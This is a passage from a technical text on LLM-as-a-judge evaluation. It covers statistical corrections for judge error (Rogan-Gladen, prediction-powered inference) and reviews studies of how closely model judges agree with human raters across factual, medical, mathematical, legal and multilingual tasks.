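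Suppose the script can't read 10 of the 100 verdicts in the first example. Six come from the 10 answers that only the judge passed, two from the 5 that only the human passed, and two from the 80 that both passed. If the evaluator drops them, 83 of the remaining 90 verdicts match. Agreement rises from 85% to 92% and kappa from 0.32 to 0.55, although the judge hasn't improved. Agreement across all 100 would be 83% if every missing verdict counted as a disagreement and 93% if every one counted as an agreement. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 92%.

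Leaving out difficult items on purpose has the same effect. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. Their percentage leaves out every item that people called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. This difference probably explains much of the gap, so both figures should cover the same items. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance agreement would have to be about 71% to produce it, and they describe the three labels (A, B and tie) as balanced, which would put chance agreement near 33%.

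### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the judge's pass rate with a simple calculation. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. In practice, the human ratings determine which answers count as truly good or bad.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

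true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 60% of a system's answers, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. The true pass rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. We can check this with 1,000 answers. About 462 are good, and the judge passes 438 of them. The other 538 are bad, and it wrongly passes 162 of those, for a total of 600 passes, or 60%.

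This judge's raw pass rate is too high for weak systems and too low for very strong ones. When 86% of answers are good, the bad answers it passes and the good answers it fails balance out. Raw scores therefore make systems look more alike than they are, even if the judge's error rates are the same for every system.

The denominator, 0.65 here, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by it magnifies errors in the inputs. With a J of 0.65, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes 1.5 points, and with a J of 0.10 it becomes 10. The judge in the 100-answer table has a sensitivity of 94% but a specificity of 33%, so its J is 0.27 and its corrected results would be unreliable.

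### Error rates for the judge's own outputs

The formula works only if the error rates apply to the answers being scored. If a judge scores its own outputs, error rates measured on other models' answers may be wrong, because self-preference can make it pass more of its own bad answers. Suppose the specificity of 70% was measured on other models' answers, but the judge catches only 50% of its own bad answers. The same observed pass rate of 60% then implies a true pass rate of (0.60 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 22%, not 46%.

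A judge's error rates can differ between the models it marks even without self-preference. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy between the two models, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points.

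| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correction formulas cannot make up for a judge that can hardly tell good answers from bad. Using shared error rates gave a worse result than no correction, with an interval that indicated the wrong direction with high confidence. Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but J was so low that the interval was too wide to be useful. The last method, which the next part explains, got the direction right but the size wrong.

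Researchers often have to apply error rates beyond the data they came from. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for a judge that decided whether points from different reviews were similar. These rates came from comparisons involving AI reviews, but the study also used them for pairs of human reviews. It rightly describes the assumption that they hold for human pairs as plausible but untested.

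### Combining a few human labels with many judge scores

Prediction-powered inference corrects a result without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge scores every output, people score a random sample of them, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error in the sample from its average score overall. If the judge passes 60% of the sample and people pass 46%, the evaluator subtracts 14 points from the judge's overall pass rate. The method also works for ratings. For the judge that scores everything one point too high, the average error in the sample would be +1.0, and subtracting it would fully correct the mean.

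A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human average in the sample + *w* × (judge's average on the other items − judge's average in the sample)

A weight *w* of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. The software chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets a weight near 0.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method and proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity-and-specificity formula. To apply these formulas to the judge with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, suppose that it alone scores 1,000 answers, and that both it and people score another 200 chosen at random.

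| Method | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | ±6.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±9.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.4 |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 |

With this judge, the sensitivity-and-specificity formula gives a less precise estimate than averaging the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini did well enough on an easier benchmark to make the formula worthwhile.

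One advantage of the formula is that the human labels can come from a different set of answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. Prediction-powered inference needs labels for a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Suppose the 200 human labels came from an earlier batch in which 80% of the answers were good. The judge would have passed 82% of that batch, an average error of +2 points, so prediction-powered inference would correct the judge's 60% pass rate on the new answers to 58%. The formula would correct it to 46%, which is the true rate.

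Arawjo gives a way to estimate how much the judge adds:

effective human labels = *n* / (1 − *r*² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of human labels, *N* is the total number of items, and *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. In the example *r*² is 0.44, so 200 labels out of 1,200 items are worth about 315, saving the evaluator 115 human ratings. Arawjo suggests aiming for an *r*² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2.

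Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system, and never fewer than 15. When comparing systems on the same questions, people should rate every system's answer to each sampled question. Evaluators should not adjust the judge's prompt using the labels they will later use to correct its scores, because the judge would then look more accurate on those items than on the rest. They should normally choose the sample before seeing any results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, and extends them to rankings in which earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next.

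### What to report

Arawjo and Fiedler both publish checklists for evaluations that use a judge. Together with the points about extraction, they suggest that an evaluator should state:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings
- the extraction details listed earlier, including each system's unreadable verdicts
- how many items people rated, how the evaluator chose them, and whether anyone used them to adjust the judge
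- who the raters were, what instructions they had, how often they agreed, and how their ratings were combined
- the full table of judge scores against human scores, with percent agreement, a chance-corrected measure (including its weights) and the average difference
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, including its own outputs, with confidence intervals
- the raw and corrected results, the correction method, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes

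For the running example, the central result would fit in a few sentences:

> The judge passed 60% of the system's answers. On a random sample of 200 answers, its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity 70%. Correcting with PPI++ gives an estimated pass rate of 46% (95% interval 41% to 52%).

If J is close to zero for any system, or differs clearly between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favorable number.

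## How far model scores agree with human raters

The best-known figure for agreement between a model judge and people still comes from MT-Bench in 2023, where GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Researchers still cite this result in support of model judges in general, but it covers only one kind of task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers in English.

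The 85% figure from the same benchmark also excludes ties. An evaluator who needs ratings instead of choices, or whose raters often see no difference between two answers, can't assume 80% agreement from the MT-Bench results. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give figures for several other tasks.

### Factual answers with a reference

Model judges agree with people most when they only have to compare a factual answer with a reference. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions about encyclopedia articles, technical support, company documents and similar material. Three annotators scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Each judge scored every answer twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped the second time, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

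The average kappa between two annotators was 0.80. The best judge, Mixtral-8x22B, averaged 0.81 with the three annotators, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.79 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.77. Han and colleagues count 27 of the 54 judges as human-level. Of these, 23 agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, and 4 agreed with them more closely.

"About as well" means within one standard deviation of the human average. The number of judges that pass depends heavily on this limit, and would be 18 at half a standard deviation and 33 at 1.96 standard deviations. The standard deviation is itself a rough estimate because it comes from only three pairs of annotators. The kappas are more informative than the count. Many judges came within a few hundredths of the human figure, and size mattered little among the better ones, with Gemma 3 27B reaching 0.81 and Llama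 3.1 405B reaching 0.79.

The conditions favored agreement. The judges had a reference answer and only a few possible scores. The annotators had relevant expertise and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks before they could continue. The models that wrote the answers were given no documents, documents from a search, or the right documents, which probably produced a wide mix of good and bad answers.

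### Health

In health care, agreement varies much more from task to task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* compares the kappas between model judges and human experts in 10 of its 134 studies. They range from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. Doctors may agree with each other much more on some of these tasks than on others, so it means little that the median is close to the human figure for factual answers.

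The same judge can agree closely with human raters on one task and poorly on another. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.88 with experts when it assessed the quality of medical images, but its scores for counseling responses correlated at only 0.48 with experts' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it validated medical concepts, but only 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. In another study, a judge agreed with experts on 80% of items, but the kappa was only 0.59 because one label was so common.

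The choice of experts can matter as much as the choice of judge. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. On about a third of the items, it gave a verdict that some expert shared but most did not. Reporting only the 83% would make this judge look reliable, even though it is wrong about half the time by the majority's standard.

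Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied chatbot replies to users with psychosis. They turned 16 published case descriptions into first-person messages and collected a reply to each from four models. Two people and three LLM judges then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether the reply validated the user's delusion.

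The two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and the researchers compared the model judges with the agreed ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56, while a majority vote of the three models reached 0.74. Using agreed ratings slightly favors the judges, as does using a majority vote of human raters.

Agreement varied widely between questions. The majority vote had a kappa of 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. Deciding what counts as embellishment takes more interpretation than spotting a referral. Each kappa rests on only 64 replies, so the exact values are uncertain, but the overall 0.74 is a poor guide for someone who mainly wants to catch replies that feed a delusion.

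The human ratings are also limited because the two raters had no clinical training, although clinicians helped write the seven questions. A model judge could agree closely with the raters and still miss something that a psychiatrist would notice.

### Expert grading

Judges do much worse at grading students' mathematics, even with a reference solution and a point-by-point rubric. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 high-school exam answers to 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. Four judges (Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2) reasoned through each answer before scoring it.

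The best model gave the expert's exact score on 37.9% of the answers, and the worst on 25.9%. A second person graded 50 randomly chosen answers with the same rubric and matched the expert's score on 82% of them.

Exact agreement is a strict test on a scale with many points, but the judges also do poorly on a looser one. Even the best judge was off by two points or more on 26.3% of the answers. The second person was never off by that much on 50 answers, which puts the human rate below about 6%.

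In some of the worst cases, the judge, Gemini, found the student's mistake and still gave far too high a score. One student wrote 2 sin 2*x* where the correct expression was sin 2*x*. Gemini labelled this a major error but gave credit for the later steps because they followed logically from the wrong expression. It awarded 11 points out of 14, and the expert awarded 2. Another student tested only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general rule, and then left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both faults but gave 10 points, compared with the expert's 5.

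Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least two points. They attribute 26 of these disagreements to how heavily a mistake should be penalized, 20 to gaps in the logic and 18 to missing steps or unusual presentation. Gemini and the expert were applying different standards, and better instructions did little to improve their agreement. The share of exact matches was between 35% and 39% with three alternative prompts, and it stayed below 40% for both Gemini and Qwen when the prompt included two graded answers to the same problem as examples. These models were current in early 2026, and newer ones may grade better.

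Experts can also disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam, all with the question, the official grading rules and the official answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro).

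The 0.77 measures how well the models agreed with each other, so it doesn't show that they graded better than the examiners. On ten of the essays, alpha was 0.75 for both the models and the examiners. The examiners' disagreement came mainly from three essays that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave these essays 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. The grading rules allow up to 1 point for a right answer with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which applies when the decisive section isn't cited.

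Of the 26 judges, 22 scored the three essays much as the two lenient examiners did, giving them an average of at least 5 points. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the essays 5.5. Across all 15 essays, its scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with that examiner's.

The correlation between two examiners' scores averaged 0.60. Six of the 26 judges had a higher average correlation with the three examiners, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest at 0.73. These figures are all rough because they come from only 15 essays. The 95% interval for the examiners' alpha, for example, runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

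### Languages other than English

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of model answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve language models, acting as judges, did the same.

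Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators most often, matching 68.8% of their verdicts. It was the only judge to do better than always giving the most common label, which would have matched 66.0%. But nine of the judges beat that constant answer on macro-F1, which gives each of the three labels equal weight, so they were not simply guessing.

Ties account for many of the disagreements. Human annotators called a tie in 94.6% of their safety verdicts, usually because neither answer was harmful, but the model judges chose ties far less often. In the Yoruba safety comparisons, three judges matched only 6% of the human verdicts because they nearly always picked a winner.

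The five best judges had an average kappa of 0.28 with the annotators and 0.46 with each other. Only one annotator labeled each pair, so the 0.28 can't be compared with agreement between annotators. The 0.28 may be low because the judges are poor, or because a second annotator would often have disagreed with the first.

The judges agreed with the human annotators most in Hindi, where their median macro-F1 was 56.2, compared with 35.4 to 44.5 in the other six languages, including English. The gap may reflect the annotators more than the languages. On naturalness, the annotators called a tie in 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French ones. The project had 15 annotators in total, so one person's habits could shape the results for a language. The languages also differed in the number of pairs, and the English answers came partly from older models.

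The best judge varied by language and criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in 12 of the 35 combinations, and eight other judges, including two of the weakest overall, led in the rest. An evaluator who picks a judge based on English results or an average across languages may therefore pick the wrong one.

### What predicts agreement

The table puts the judges' results beside the human ones. The measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

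| Study | Task | People with each other | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Factual answers with a reference | Kappa 0.80 | Kappa up to 0.81 |
| Reese and colleagues | Yes-or-no safety questions | Kappa 0.80 | Kappa up to 0.75 |
| Mao and colleagues | Students' mathematics, in points | 82% exact matches | Up to 38% exact matches |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Legal essays, 0 to 10 | Average correlation 0.60 | Average correlation up to 0.73 |
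| Mikhailov and colleagues | Choices in seven languages | Not measured | Average kappa 0.28 for the five best |

Agreement tends to be higher when a criterion concerns something a reader can point to in the text. The referral question in the psychosis study is one example. The health review gives another, in which a judge checked 13,290 individual statements in hospital summaries and agreed with experts on 89% of them. Agreement on counseling responses was lower, at 73%. In the multilingual comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better on relevance and truthfulness than on naturalness.

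A reference answer helps by giving every grader the same standard. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues removed the official answer from the prompt, alpha among the three leading models fell from 0.77 to 0.47. The evidence is partly indirect, because this alpha measures agreement between models, and agreement with the examiners needn't fall by the same amount. The mathematics results show that a reference isn't enough when the grader has to decide how many points to deduct for a mistake.

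Agreement also depends on how much the outputs in the sample vary in quality. On JudgeBench, a 2024 set of difficult pairs that Han and colleagues mention, many strong model judges did only slightly better than chance.

Training human raters can make them agree more with each other, which raises the level of agreement a model judge can reach with them. The annotators of factual answers completed a pilot with feedback. The Thai examiners did not practice together before grading, because Akarajaradwong and colleagues wanted to study the differences that joint practice would have removed. An evaluator who trains raters to follow one interpretation must first decide that the interpretation is right.

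Skill at a task doesn't guarantee skill at grading it. Mao and colleagues point out that language models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, yet the judges graded it badly. Eight of the judges in the Thai study also took the exam. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest total, 8 points out of 30, but the scores it gave as a judge had a correlation of 0.75 with one examiner's. That was slightly higher than Claude 4.6 Opus's correlation with any of the three examiners.

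Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In the multilingual study, when one of the five best judges was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time. A majority vote of the five scored slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and in the psychosis study a vote of three judges did no better than the best one alone. In the health review, panels of judges ranked near the top for percent agreement, but they worked on different tasks from most of the single judges.

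### Text by people and text by models

Judges also agree with human graders more about text that a model wrote than about text that a person wrote. Mao and colleagues had several smaller language models answer the same 14 problems as if they were students, and experts graded these 224 solutions the same way they had graded the students' answers. The two sets had a similar mix of low, medium and high scores.

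| Judge | Exact matches, students | Exact matches, models | Off by two or more, students | Off by two or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

The gap isn't explained by some judges scoring solutions from their own model family. The solutions came from DeepSeek, InternLM, Mistral, Phi and Qwen models, so two of the four judges scored some from their own family. DeepSeek was one of these and improved the least, by 12 points, while Gemini, which was not, improved the most, by 30.

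Mao and colleagues suggest that students make more varied and less predictable mistakes than models do. Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave lower probabilities to the steps in students' faulty passages than to those in the models' faulty passages. Untidy writing seems to matter less. When the researchers rewrote 72 answers that Gemini had misjudged by at least two points, standardizing the format but keeping the reasoning, Gemini still misjudged 89% of them by that much.

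Part of the gap could come from transcription errors, since software had to read the students' handwriting. The researchers removed answers in which these errors might have affected the grade, but they may have missed some.

This result is partly reassuring for people evaluating language models, because the text they score is usually model-written. But it matters for evaluations that compare models with people. A judge tested only on model answers may be much less accurate on human answers, and the scores for the two groups would then have different amounts of error.

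### A judge's own outputs

None of these results shows directly whether a judge's scores agree less with human ratings for its own outputs than for other models' outputs. To find out, an evaluator would calculate agreement separately for the two groups, using the same raters and questions.

Some of the studies' overall figures include scores that models gave their own outputs. All four models that wrote the factual answers in *Judge's Verdict* were also judges. One of them, Mixtral-8x22B, had the highest kappa in the study, 0.81, which is based partly on its scores for its own answers. In the Thai study, Claude 4.6 Opus was one of the five candidates whose essays everyone graded, so three of the 15 essays it scored were its own, far too few to compare with the other 12. Reese and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing judges that had written none of the replies.

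The closest evidence comes from Mikhailov and colleagues, who measured whether judges favored answers from their own model family more than the annotators and unrelated judges did. In nine of 12 pairings of a judge and the model that wrote the answers, the judge favored its own family by 5 to 11 points. GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points, but Llama 3.3 70B disfavored its own by 3.2. The average effect was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), and smallest for safety (1.7). A judge scoring its own outputs is therefore most likely to disagree with people on the most subjective criteria.

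An evaluator without human ratings can at least replace the judge and see whether the results change. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check 26 models, including other Claude models, for behavior such as flattery and claims to have feelings. With GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the ranking of the models hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.96), so a large bias toward the judge's own model family is unlikely. People might still rank the models differently, because judges from different companies can share the same errors. In the multilingual study, judges from different families agreed about as much as judges from the same family.

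### Can judges replace human raters?

On factual answers, half the judges agreed with the annotators about as well as another annotator would have, or better, which supports the view that a good judge can replace a human rater. The evidence is weaker for the psychosis replies. The best judge was close to the human figure overall, but the judges' majority vote did poorly on one of the most important questions.

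The opposing view is that each new task needs its own comparison with people, and the mathematics results are the strongest evidence for it. The mathematics task resembles the factual one in that the judges had a reference and people applied the rubric consistently. Yet the best judge matched the expert less than half as often as a second person did, and the factual results gave no reason to expect this. Weaker models don't explain the difference, since the mathematics study used newer judges than most of those in *Judge's Verdict*.

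Replacing a human rater with a model can also remove an interpretation that the grading rules permit. On the Thai essays, alpha rises from 0.36 to 0.72 if Claude takes the strict examiner's place on the panel, because this removes the strict interpretation. Choosing the judge that agrees best with the average examiner has the same effect, since two of the three examiners were lenient. The people who set the exam should decide whether to keep the strict interpretation, because it can't be decided from agreement figures.

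The evidence supports checking each task separately, and even a small sample can reveal a large gap in agreement. Suppose a model judge and a second person each grade the same 50 mathematics answers, and the judge matches the expert on 38% of them while the person matches on 82%. That gap of 44 points is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller gaps require much larger samples to detect. In the psychosis study, the difference between the best judge's 0.75 and the human 0.80 could be due to chance even with 448 verdicts.
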